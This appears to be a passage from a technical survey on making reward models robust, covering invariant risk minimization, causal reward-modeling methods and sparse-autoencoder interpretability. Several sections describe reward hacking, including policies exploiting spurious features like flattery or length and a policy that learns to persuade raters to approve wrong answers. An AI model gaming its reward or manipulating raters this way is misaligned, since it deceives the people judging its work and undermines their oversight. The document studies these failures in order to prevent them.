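A variant of the earlier example illustrates the method. The noise in $Y$ has variance 1 in every environment. In environment A, $X_1$ and the noise in $X_2$ also have variance 1. Environment B raises the variance of $X_1$ to 10, and environment C instead raises the noise variance of $X_2$ to 4.

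| Variables used | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance of $Y$: 2 | variance of $Y$: 11 | variance of $Y$: 2 |
| $X_1$ | coefficient 1 | coefficient 1 | coefficient 1 |
| $X_2$ | coefficient 0.67 | coefficient 0.92 | coefficient 0.33 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

With plenty of data from A and B, the set containing $X_1$ alone and the pair both pass. These sets share only $X_1$, so the method correctly identifies it as a cause. But a developer who had tested only the pair would have found a relationship that was perfectly stable across A and B, even though it included an effect of $Y$ and would fail in environment C.

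When the data are weak, the method tends to identify no causes. With a single environment it never identifies any, because even the empty set passes the test. The number of subsets also limits the method, since 50 features have about $10^{15}$ subsets. Analysts can create environments by splitting one data set, but only by a variable that $Y$ does not influence. For preference data, they could split by the date of the prompt but not by the number of users who later praised the response.

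### Learning an invariant representation

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables, and images and texts arrive as pixels and tokens. It would also reject $X_1$ in the original example, because the noise in $Y$ changes with $v$. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to avoid both problems. A network learns a representation $\Phi$ of the input together with a predictor $w$ that uses it:

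$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e \mathcal R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}\mathcal R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $\mathcal R^e$ is the average error in training environment $e$. The constraint means that nobody could improve the predictor in any one environment by refitting $w$ there. For squared error, this holds when the average of $Y$ at each value of $\Phi$ is the same in all environments where that value occurs. A representation that keeps $X_1$ satisfies the constraint. One that keeps $X_2$ does not, because its best coefficient depends on $v$.

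Solving this problem exactly is very hard, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes $w$ at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\left[\mathcal R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\mathcal R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The derivative is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error in that environment.

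The best-known test is Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong. Each picture is red or green, and the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so colour predicts the label better than the digit does. In the test environment, the colour matches only 10% of the time. In a simplified version with one bit for the digit and one for the colour, the predictor from ordinary training is wrong on 90% of test cases, while the predictor from invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses only the digit and is wrong on 25%.

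Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear data, a relationship that stays the same across enough sufficiently varied training environments stays the same across all environments. With 100 input variables and a representation that keeps 10 dimensions, the theorem requires about 100 training environments, though they found that two were often enough in practice. They did not prove a similar result for nonlinear data.

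### How many environments it takes

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model with invariant features, whose relationship to the label is the same in every environment, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose relationship to the label varies. Given the label $y=\pm1$, the environmental features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$, where $\mu_e$ depends on the environment. When the observed data are a linear function of all the features and each environment supplies unlimited data, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if the number of training environments exceeds $d_e$, apart from degenerate cases.

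With too few training environments, IRM can fail because a combination of unstable features can look invariant. Suppose two environmental features have variance 1 and means $y\mu_e$, with $\mu_1=(1,2)$ in one environment and $\mu_2=(3,1)$ in the other. Neither feature is stable, but the first plus twice the second has mean $5y$ in both environments, so this combination passes the invariance test. Used alone, it predicts the label correctly 98.7% of the time. If the only truly invariant feature has mean $y$ and variance 1, that feature is correct 84% of the time, so IRM will select a predictor that uses the combination. In a new environment with $\mu=(-1,-2)$, the combination is correct 1.3% of the time. A third training environment would generally have ruled it out. With $d_e$ environmental features and at most $d_e$ training environments, such a combination always exists if the vectors $\mu_e$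 are linearly independent.

Adding training environments does not solve the problem when the data are a nonlinear function of the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, each with variance 1, one version differs from the best invariant predictor on only about four in a million training inputs, so its invariance penalty is tiny. A typical training input lies about 10 units from its environment's mean. With ten training environments, this version matches an ordinarily trained predictor on more than 99.9% of inputs from any new environment whose mean lies at least 44 units from each training mean and from that mean's mirror image. If the environmental features are reversed strongly enough there, it is wrong more than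 97% of the time.

Like the proof by Fluri and colleagues, this construction shows that a bad solution exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. It still means that IRM has no guarantee of working far from the training environments, which is where optimization takes a policy.

### Whether the penalty captures invariance

The practical penalty is weaker than the constraint it replaces. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows this with the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The digit now agrees with the label 90% of the time. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The table reports half the mean squared error, with labels coded as $\pm1$.

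| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the scaling condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third method requires the derivative in IRMv1 to be exactly zero, which is the limit of a very large $\lambda$. It relies on the colour even more than ordinary training does. Its predictor outputs 0.96 when digit and colour both point to the label $+1$. The average label in such cases is 0.95 in the first training environment but 0 in the test environment, so the relationship is far from invariant. Yet rescaling the predictor would not reduce its error in either training environment, because any gain on these cases would be offset by losses on others. The result stays the same however many training environments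 are added, if the colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each.

Kamath and colleagues also show that the exact conditions are fragile. They started from three environments in which the scaling condition gives a good predictor and changed the probabilities by at most 0.005, about as much as sampling error might. The only remaining solution was to always predict 0. IRMv1 with a moderate $\lambda$ is less sensitive to such errors, but nobody has a principled way to choose $\lambda$.

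Another family of methods requires the error itself to be equal across environments. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows how this requirement can select an effect instead of a cause. If only the noise in $Y$ varies in the earlier example $X_1\to Y\to X_2$, then predicting $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ gives an error that varies with that noise. Using $X_2$ itself as the prediction gives an error variance of exactly 1 in every environment, so the equal-error rule selects $X_2$.

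### Comparisons with ordinary training

Experiments on real images have been disappointing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets. Each test hid one environment during training. They concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best published methods. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) gives these accuracies for five of the datasets:

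| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 47.6% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 33.9% |
| Average | 63.3% | 61.6% |

Most of the difference in the average comes from DomainNet. In *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024), ordinary training again scored higher, at 60.6% against 58.0%, on a set of art, clip art, product pictures and photographs.

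These datasets may be a poor test of invariance, because the environment changes the style of the images but probably not their relationship to the labels. In Colored MNIST, the relationship between colour and label does change. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that, with this relationship reversed, ordinary training reached 21.1% accuracy and IRM reached 21.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's own method reached 59.9%.

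IRM had done much better in the original experiments, partly because of how researchers chose settings such as $\lambda$. Kamath and colleagues note that Arjovsky and colleagues chose them using results from the test environment. On the original problem, IRMv1 with random settings still had a clearly lower test error than ordinary training, but the network that scored best on the training objective did worse than always predicting 0. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings always requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, so a method without a rule for choosing them is incomplete. A developer who tunes a reward model on validation data makes such an assumption too.

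IRMv1 helps on synthetic data built to contain an invariant relationship. In a regression test in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), test error was 1.37 with ordinary training and either 1.00 or 0.62 with IRMv1, depending on how the optimizer enforced the constraint. The ideal predictor's error was 0.46.

More recent work has not changed this picture much. *Moment Alignment* (2025) still describes ordinary training as the standard baseline for predicting in new environments. Researchers still use IRM as a comparison method, for example in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), and *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026) applies it to predicting harmful vibrations in drilling. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) notes that the main invariance methods were designed for classifying images or tables and had not been adapted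 to fine-tuning language models for text generation. Evidence from images is therefore only a rough guide to reward models. Some reward models now use causal ideas to ignore features such as length.

### Optimization as a new environment

Invariance can be refuted by collecting new ratings. Suppose that in the labelled data, a correct answer scores 2 points higher than an incorrect one, other features being equal. If raters judge an optimized policy's responses and the difference is only 0.5, the relationship has changed. Small changes are as easy to miss as small interactions between features.

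When invariant causal prediction fails to detect changes across environments, it keeps too many sets of features, so it names fewer causes but its guarantee still holds. Missed changes are riskier for a developer who has picked one set of features and takes the lack of a detected change as permission to optimize, because weak data then make the proxy look safer than it is.

Even perfect data from past environments would not guarantee that a relationship holds in a new one. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the pair was stable across A and B but failed in C. Kamath and colleagues prove a more general version for environments that depend continuously on a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. In one such family, a predictor is invariant for every $\theta$ below 1/4 but fails for some larger value, so even infinitely many training environments from that lower range would not expose the failure.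 If the dependence on $\theta$ is analytic, meaning that a function's behaviour on any small interval determines it everywhere, and inputs and labels have finitely many values, almost any two environments are enough to expose such a failure. But there is no obvious reason why the change from ordinary writing to optimized writing should be analytic in this sense.

Optimization can also change how the labels are produced. A policy might learn to defend wrong answers so persuasively that raters approve of them. Raters would then score answers higher than before at the same level of accuracy, which amounts to an intervention on $Y$, the one kind that Peters and colleagues exclude. Earlier environments could differ in topic, date and raters without revealing this, because no earlier writer had learned to exploit the raters in this way. Each labeled round of iterated RLHF would be a more relevant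 environment, though the policy could still learn a new kind of persuasion in the next round.

A developer also needs a set of features small enough that their values recur in new responses and complete enough to determine the target. The target is by definition a function of the prompt and the response, so its relationship to the complete text is the same in every environment. This invariance is trivial, and it is useless because new responses hardly ever repeat a labelled text word for word. With only a few features, such as accuracy and clarity, new responses share many values with labelled ones, so the labels carry over. But the relationship may then change across environments because other properties of the text also affect the target.

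### Causes outside their observed range

Even a correct and complete set of causes does not determine how those causes act at values outside the data. Suppose the amount of detail, $x$, is the only cause of a response's value, and $x$ lies between 0 and 1 in every labelled response. The value might equal $x$ everywhere, or it might equal $x$ up to 1 and $2-x$ beyond that, because too much detail makes the answer hard to find. Both functions are causal and invariant, and both fit every label. For a response with $x=3$, the first gives 3 and the second gives −1.

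IRM's definition of invariance does not distinguish between them, since it compares environments only at feature values they share. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) likewise proves that its causal predictor is optimal only for feature values within the observed range. Christiansen and colleagues show that when interventions push the inputs outside that range, prediction requires strong assumptions about the function's form. Their method, NILE, assumes the function continues in a straight line beyond the data, which would give 3 in this example.

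A slope limit is a weaker choice for the second assumption. If the value is 1 at $x=1$ and changes by at most 1 per unit of $x$, it lies between −1 and 3 at $x=3$, a range that includes both functions. Slope limits are much more useful if the causes are known, because changes in other features no longer count as distance. If only two of ten coordinates are causes, placing a label within 0.1 of every point takes 25 labels instead of almost ten million. These labels cover only values from 0 to 1, however, and a policy rewarded for more detail may move outside that range.

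## Reward models trained to ignore spurious features

The methods in the previous section compare environments to find which features to ignore. Preference data rarely come divided into suitable environments, so researchers who apply causal ideas to reward models usually supply this information another way, often by naming a feature that should not affect the score. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally describes a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". For reward models, the usual examples are length, formatting and flattery.

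They also define what it means to ignore a feature. Let $z$ be a prompt with its response, and let $z(a)$ be the text as it would have been if some attribute had the value $a$. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to the attribute if

$$\hat R(z(a)) = \hat R(z(a')) \quad\text{for all } a, a'.$$

If a reward model ignores a spurious attribute, such as an opening compliment, adding or removing that attribute must leave every score unchanged. Some methods aim for this directly, while others make the reward model more sensitive to the attributes that should matter. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also makes this distinction.

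### Making scores independent of a named feature

Checking the definition requires pairs of texts that differ only in the attribute, and these are hard to obtain. A 100-word response has no obvious 50-word counterpart. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, therefore enforce a consequence of invariance instead, that scores are statistically independent of the attribute. They sort responses into bins, for example by length, and minimize

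$$-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat R(x,y_w)-\hat R(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}).$$

The first term is the ordinary preference loss, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. In the second term, $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are by comparing the averages, under each distribution, of functions with a limited kernel norm. It is zero if the distributions match.

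Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, in their causal model, independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often changing the attribute changes the output. One of their examples can be adapted to reward models. Suppose half of all responses open with a compliment and, independently, half are informal. A reward model gives 1 point to informal responses with a compliment and formal responses without one, and 0 to the rest. Half the responses with a compliment score 1, and so do half of those without, so the penalty is zero. Yet adding or removing a compliment changes every score, and a policy that writes informally gains a point whenever it adds a compliment to a response.

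Requiring rewards to be independent of a spurious feature can also penalize a reward model that already ignores the feature. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used 1,727 examples in which a user suggests an answer to a question. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response with probability 80% and to the rejected one with probability 20%. A reward model that ignores this phrase and gives 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one would have an average score of 0.8 for responses with the phrase and 0.2 for those without, so it would be penalized. A conditional version of the method applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses, so the same reward model would incur no penalty.

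The results fit this calculation. After reinforcement learning with a standard reward model, Llama-3 8B used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this share to 62.6%, and the conditional one to 19.8%.

But the conditional version is not always better. Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned one particular concept, such as food. The table shows accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, then the size of the bias (zero means no bias), both averaged over three concepts.

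| Reviews | Standard reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1%, 13.9 | 97.7%, 3.8 | 98.6%, 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9%, 18.2 | 88.0%, 11.7 | 57.6%, 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0%, 9.9 | 65.3%, 2.3 | 82.4%, 1.8 |

The conditional penalty reduced bias the most on all three datasets, but it made film review classification much less accurate. Veitch and colleagues had already warned that a penalty suited to one causal structure can fail on another, and a developer may not know which structure produced the data.

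Wang and colleagues also tested length and demographic discrimination. For length, both versions had higher win rates than a standard reward model with an explicit length penalty. For discrimination, they trained on Anthropic's dialogue data and tested on a separate set of hypothetical decisions about people, the closest they came to an out-of-distribution test. The average discrimination score was 0.121 with the standard reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one.

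Exact invariance to an attribute would often be undesirable. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can depend only on variables that the attribute does not affect. A response's length affects how complete, detailed and clear it can be, so a reward model exactly invariant to length would generally have to ignore those qualities.

### Training on edited responses

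Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, name the attributes that should matter instead of those that should not. Their method, Crome, assumes that the target depends only on the prompt and a few causal attributes, such as factual accuracy, and that this relationship stays the same across raters and writers. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five such attributes and helps to create two kinds of training pair:

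- In a causal pair, it rewrites a response to make one attribute better or worse. The label favours the better version.
- A neutral pair consists of two existing responses placed under an unrelated prompt. The label is a tie, because neither response answers the prompt.

With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two scores in a pair, the loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{original, causal}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{neutral}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

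The second sum is smallest when $\Delta = 0$, so it trains the reward model to give both responses in a neutral pair the same score.

Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They added only those new pairs that a standard reward model judged wrongly or with little confidence, which gave them about 3.5 times as much data. They compared Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing responses to other prompts. The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, first for a version that compares two responses directly and then for one that scores each separately.

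| Test set | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (in distribution) | 74.6%, 74.6% | 75.2%, 74.8% | 74.0%, 74.0% |
| RewardBench | 81.2%, 79.1% | 82.5%, 83.5% | 87.8%, 85.5% |
| reWordBench | 60.0%, 61.5% | 64.7%, 65.7% | 72.7%, 69.8% |

A developer who looked only at held-out pairs from the training distribution would have ranked Crome last. On RewardBench, its largest gain was in safety, where accuracy rose from 74.7% with RRM to 87.1% with Crome in the direct-comparison version. Crome improved on RRM by 1.1 to 5.5 points with the two other base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The third benchmark, reWordBench, applies edits that should not change which response is better, such as typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and random Twitter handles. Crome's training had not targeted any of these edits.

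Crome reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Srivastava and colleagues used three reward models to pick the best of several responses to harmful prompts. With two candidates, between 32% and 33% of these attacks produced a harmful response under each model. With the stronger selection of 32 candidates, the rate rose to 39.4% for Crome, 41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for the standard model.

Training on neutral pairs doesn't guarantee invariance, and neither does the independence penalty. Suppose a reward model gives every irrelevant response 0 and adds a length bonus to the score of every relevant one. It scores both responses in a neutral pair equally, so its neutral loss is as low as possible, but it still favours padding in relevant responses. The reWordBench results suggest that the trained models didn't simply learn this solution, since every version trained with neutral pairs did better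 than a version trained on causal pairs alone.

Edits to a causal attribute can also change spurious features. Making a response more detailed, for example, usually makes it longer. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this, but their theorem, which bounds the error in the learned causal effects, assumes that changing a causal attribute leaves the spurious features alone. It also assumes perfect edits, binary attributes and a target that is a quadratic function of those attributes. Mouli and colleagues (2022) show in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* that edited data may fail to produce invariance if the system making the edits has to guess the context of each input.

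### Splitting the representation in two

CausalRM, from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, doesn't require anyone to name an attribute. A language model turns a prompt and response into a vector $h$, and an encoder maps $h$ to a "causal" part $c$ with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part $n$ with 512. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in $c$. A second, adversarial head learns to predict the rater's preference from $n$, while the encoder learns to make that prediction as poor as possible. The full objective is

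$$\min_{\text{all other parts}}\;\max_{\text{adversarial head}}\;\; \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}^{c} + \lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}^{n} + \lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_4\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the ordinary preference loss and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial head's preference loss. The two KL terms limit how much information $c$ and $n$ carry, and $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in reconstructing $h$ from $c$ and $n$. In practice, gradient reversal flips the sign of the adversarial head's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so one update trains both the head and the encoder.

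This objective separates information by whether it predicts the labels, not by whether it is causal or spurious. If flattery predicts the labels, the encoder can reduce the objective by removing flattery from $n$. The reconstruction term then favours keeping it in $c$, the part that determines the reward.

Yang and colleagues prove that a learned representation can recover the true causal part if the representation has the same distribution in every environment and the environments differ enough in their spurious features. But the training objective doesn't compare environments, so it doesn't enforce the same distribution across them.

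They trained reward models on solutions to school and competition math problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and on Anthropic's dialogue data, using Qwen2.5-7B. The baselines were a standard reward model; GoalRM, which adds a contrastive training objective; and InfoRM, the compressed reward model from Miao and colleagues. The table gives the average accuracy on preference pairs.

| Reward model | Math, in distribution | Math, other datasets | Dialogue, in distribution | Dialogue, other datasets |
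|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 71.1% | 60.7% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 59.8% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 72.3% | 62.3% |

Every reward model did better on math datasets other than the original ones, so the other datasets are a weak test of difficult generalization.

Reinforcement learning produced larger differences. Policies trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of in-distribution math problems and 89.6% of out-of-distribution ones, compared with 67.8% and 83.1% for the standard reward model. GoalRM came close to CausalRM, with 72.5% and 88.5%. InfoRM had worked well in Miao and colleagues' dialogue experiments, but training with it here reduced accuracy from the starting policy's 66.9% and 80.0% to 48.0% and 49.9%. Its policy often failed to give the final answer in the required format. In dialogue, with Qwen3-Max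 as the judge, CausalRM's policy won 54.8% and lost 12.1% of in-distribution comparisons with the standard reward model's policy. Out of distribution, it won 51.3% and lost 16.1%.

Yang and colleagues tested invariance to two attributes. The first was the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", which they added to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses. On test data where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses, the standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data. The drop was 4.0 points for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. CausalRM's accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 67.1% for a model trained with the penalty from Wang and colleagues, even though that penalty targets a named attribute. The phrase neither flatters the user nor agrees with anything, although Yang and colleagues treat this as a test of sycophancy.

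The second attribute was length. When correct math solutions were grouped by length, CausalRM's average scores had a standard deviation of 0.03 across the groups, compared with 0.09 for the penalty. Because the groups contain different solutions, this result supports independence from length but not counterfactual invariance.

### Averaging over suspicious features

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They work with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In one of their examples, a step requires $x$ to be at least 5 and at most −5, yet it scores 0.973. Their method has three stages:

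1. Train sparse autoencoders, networks that describe the reward model's activations using a small number of active features. The training objective is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features.
2. Label reasoning steps as hacked if they are wrong but score highly. Select the features whose average activity differs significantly between hacked steps and all others.
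3. When scoring a new step, replace each selected feature's activity with a range of typical values. Calculate the score for each value and average the results, weighted by how common the values are.

For example, suppose a feature is active in 20% of steps, and one step scores 0.9 with the feature on and 0.4 with it off. That step's adjusted score is $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.4=0.5$, whether or not the feature was originally active.

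The justification is the backdoor formula, which removes the influence of a common cause $Z$ on $X$ and $Y$:

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X)] = \sum_{v}\mathbb E[Y\mid X, Z=v]\,P(Z=v).$$

Here $X$ is the reasoning, $Y$ its score and $Z$ a feature such as style or length. The formula fits poorly because the text itself determines its style and length, so no data can show how raters would score the same text at another length. The method measures how editing the reward model's activations changes its score, not how the reasoning affects human labels.

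Song and colleagues built the autoencoders from 18,000 solutions to training problems in GSM8K and MATH, and tested the method on the same two benchmarks. Across three policies and two reward models, the method raised average accuracy over the unadjusted reward models from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. They didn't report results on other datasets or test invariance to any named attribute. Adjusting the selected features lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average, while adjusting random features had almost no effect. The impossible step in their example would still score above 0.9 after a reduction of that size.

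The selection rule is also flawed because it keeps features that are unusually inactive on hacked steps as well as those that are unusually active. A feature that correctly indicates sound reasoning would probably be less active on hacked steps, so the method could average away useful information.

### Flattery can be a real cause of the label

The most serious objection is that the "causal" features of a response may include flattery. Raters read the whole response, so a compliment may influence their choice. If it does, a reward model that captured every cause of the label would still reward flattery. Wang and colleagues concede this in their causal diagram, which includes an arrow from the spurious feature directly to the label. They also state that "true" causality in their paper means what the user believes to be true.

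Suppose two responses have qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be 1 if the response contains a compliment and 0 if it does not. Raters choose the first response with probability

$$\sigma\big(q_1-q_2+0.5\,(f_1-f_2)\big).$$

Raters may be biased, in which case the target is $q$, or people may value encouragement, in which case the target is $q+0.5f$. Both explanations imply the same probability for every possible comparison. If a compliment were added at random to one of two equally good responses, the response with the compliment would win 62% of the time. This would show that compliments affect raters' preferences, but not whether the target should include them.

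This problem is harder than the one with the five summaries, where labelling the rest would have settled which target was right. Here, the claim that flattery is spurious cannot be tested with these raters' preferences alone, even if they label every possible response. Searching for invariant causes does not help either, because if raters in every environment like compliments to the same degree, the search correctly identifies compliments as a cause of the label.

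Judging whether a feature is spurious can be difficult even in a controlled experiment, as the phrase "Yes, you are right." shows. In the prompt template that Wang and colleagues used, the user always suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true, and a tutor might consider it a helpful part of the response. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) argues that addressing spurious correlations requires being clearer about what they are.

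### Other sources for the missing judgement

The best reply is that developers can compare several sets of preference labels. Suppose ordinary users prefer the response with a compliment in 62% of otherwise equal comparisons, but professional fact-checkers prefer it in only 50%. Someone still has to decide whose preferences define the target, but the disagreement shows that this decision affects whether compliments are rewarded. If both groups liked compliments equally, comparing their labels would not reveal that there was a choice to make.

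Expert labels are most convincing where people agree on what counts as good. In mathematics, Song and colleagues could use correctness to identify steps that received a high reward but deserved a low score. Crome relies on a language model to identify what makes a response good, and its judgements are easier to obtain but more open to dispute. In the direct-comparison version of Crome, replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemma-3-27B reduced the advantage over RRM on RewardBench from 5.3 points to 2.6, so the choice of language model may matter.

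*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests assigning response templates at random, so that format varies independently of content. A developer could then estimate how format affects preferences, but would not know whether that effect is legitimate. To find out, the developer could show raters two versions of a response that differ only in format and ask whether the difference makes the response better. If raters say no but still favour one format when they don't notice the difference, the developer has good reason to treat their preference as a bias.

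### Testing named and unnamed attributes

Once someone has decided that an attribute should not matter, a developer can measure a reward model's sensitivity to it by editing only that attribute and comparing the scores. This requires no new human labels. The same test works for attributes that should matter. Yang and colleagues replaced the final answer in correct math solutions with a wrong one, using 100 preference pairs from each of seven datasets. The score fell in 86.1% of cases with CausalRM, 65.0% with the standard reward model and 29.1% with InfoRM.

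Attributes such as formality are harder to edit, because a language model that rewrites a response may also make other changes, such as removing HTML tags. *RATE* (2024) addresses this by rewriting the text a second time to restore the original attribute, then comparing the two rewrites. Both should contain similar unintended changes, which therefore largely cancel out.

Adding a named attribute to responses and rescoring them can show that a reward model is sensitive to that attribute, but can't prove that the model ignores it in all responses. If a developer adds a compliment to 1,000 randomly chosen responses and no score changes by more than 0.1, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of responses from the same source would show a larger change. An optimized policy is a different source, so the developer has to repeat the test on its responses.

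No comparable test exists for attributes that nobody has thought of. Srivastava and colleagues say it remains an open question whether Crome can handle spurious features very different from those in its training data. Benchmarks such as reWordBench don't settle this, because people had to think of each edit first. Before the math experiments, a developer listing suspicious features would probably have included length, tone and formatting, but could easily have overlooked leaving out the final answer, the failure that ruined InfoRM's policy.

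## Interpreting what a reward model computes

Limits on slope or norm restrict a function without describing how anything calculates it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the calculation from a network's weights and activations, the numbers that its layers produce for a given input. An explanation of how a reward model calculates its scores would justify trusting them on new responses if two premises hold:

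- The mechanism premise is that the reward model produces its scores by a known mechanism, and that this mechanism keeps producing them on off-distribution responses.
- The tracking premise is that the mechanism's output still follows the target on those responses.

Computation on the weights could in principle prove the mechanism premise, because that premise concerns only the proxy. The tracking premise also depends on what people value, since it concerns the gap between the proxy and those values.

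### An adder and a lookup table

Suppose one circuit adds any two whole numbers, while another looks up the answer in a table. The table stores the correct sums for all million pairs of numbers below 1,000, and the circuit returns 0 for any other pair. No test using only numbers below 1,000 can tell the two circuits apart, because both always return the correct sum in that range.

An inspector can tell them apart immediately by looking inside. The adder works in binary and consists of 32 copies of one small component, one for each digit. Each copy takes one digit from each number and a carry from the previous copy, and produces a digit of the sum and a new carry. The three binary inputs have only eight combinations, so the inspector can check them all by hand and then check that every copy passes its carry to the next. These checks establish what the circuit does on about $1.8\times10^{19}$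 pairs of numbers.

It also shows that the last copy's carry is lost, so 3 billion plus 2 billion comes out as 705,032,704. An observer who had watched the circuit handle numbers below 1,000 and described it as "adding" would have been wrong about sums this large. The mechanism premise requires a description that is also correct on the new inputs.

Inspecting the circuit can't show that a sum is the right thing to calculate. Suppose a shop uses the adder to bill customers for two items and takes 10% off orders above 2,000. In the tests, no total exceeded 1,998. For items costing 2,000 and 1,000, the circuit returns 3,000 but the customer owes 2,700, so the tracking premise is false even though the mechanism works as described.

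### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to discover the components of a trained reward model, unlike those of the adder, which an engineer designed. Neurons, the individual units in a network's hidden layers, are the obvious candidates, but Anthropic (2023) argued that they are not a natural unit for human understanding, partly because many of them respond to several unrelated inputs.

Sparse autoencoders look for better units. Let $h$ be the activations of one layer for some text. The autoencoder describes them with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once:

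$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts both matrices and $b$ to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Other versions, such as the one in Causal Reward Adjustment, replace TopK with a penalty on the total activity of the features. Researchers then collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what those texts have in common.

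A reward model suits this method because its last step is usually a weighted sum of activations, $\hat R = w\cdot h + c$. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that adapts interpretability tools to reward models, treats the weight vector $w$ as the natural axis for every question about them. If $d_i$ is the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ for feature $i$, then

$$\hat R \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + \text{constant}.$$

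A feature for needless apologies with activity 3 and $w\cdot d_i = -0.2$ would subtract 0.6 points from the score. The breakdown is only as accurate as the reconstruction of $h$. Features in earlier layers affect the score through the later layers, so researchers measure their effect by changing a feature's activity, running the rest of the network and comparing the scores.

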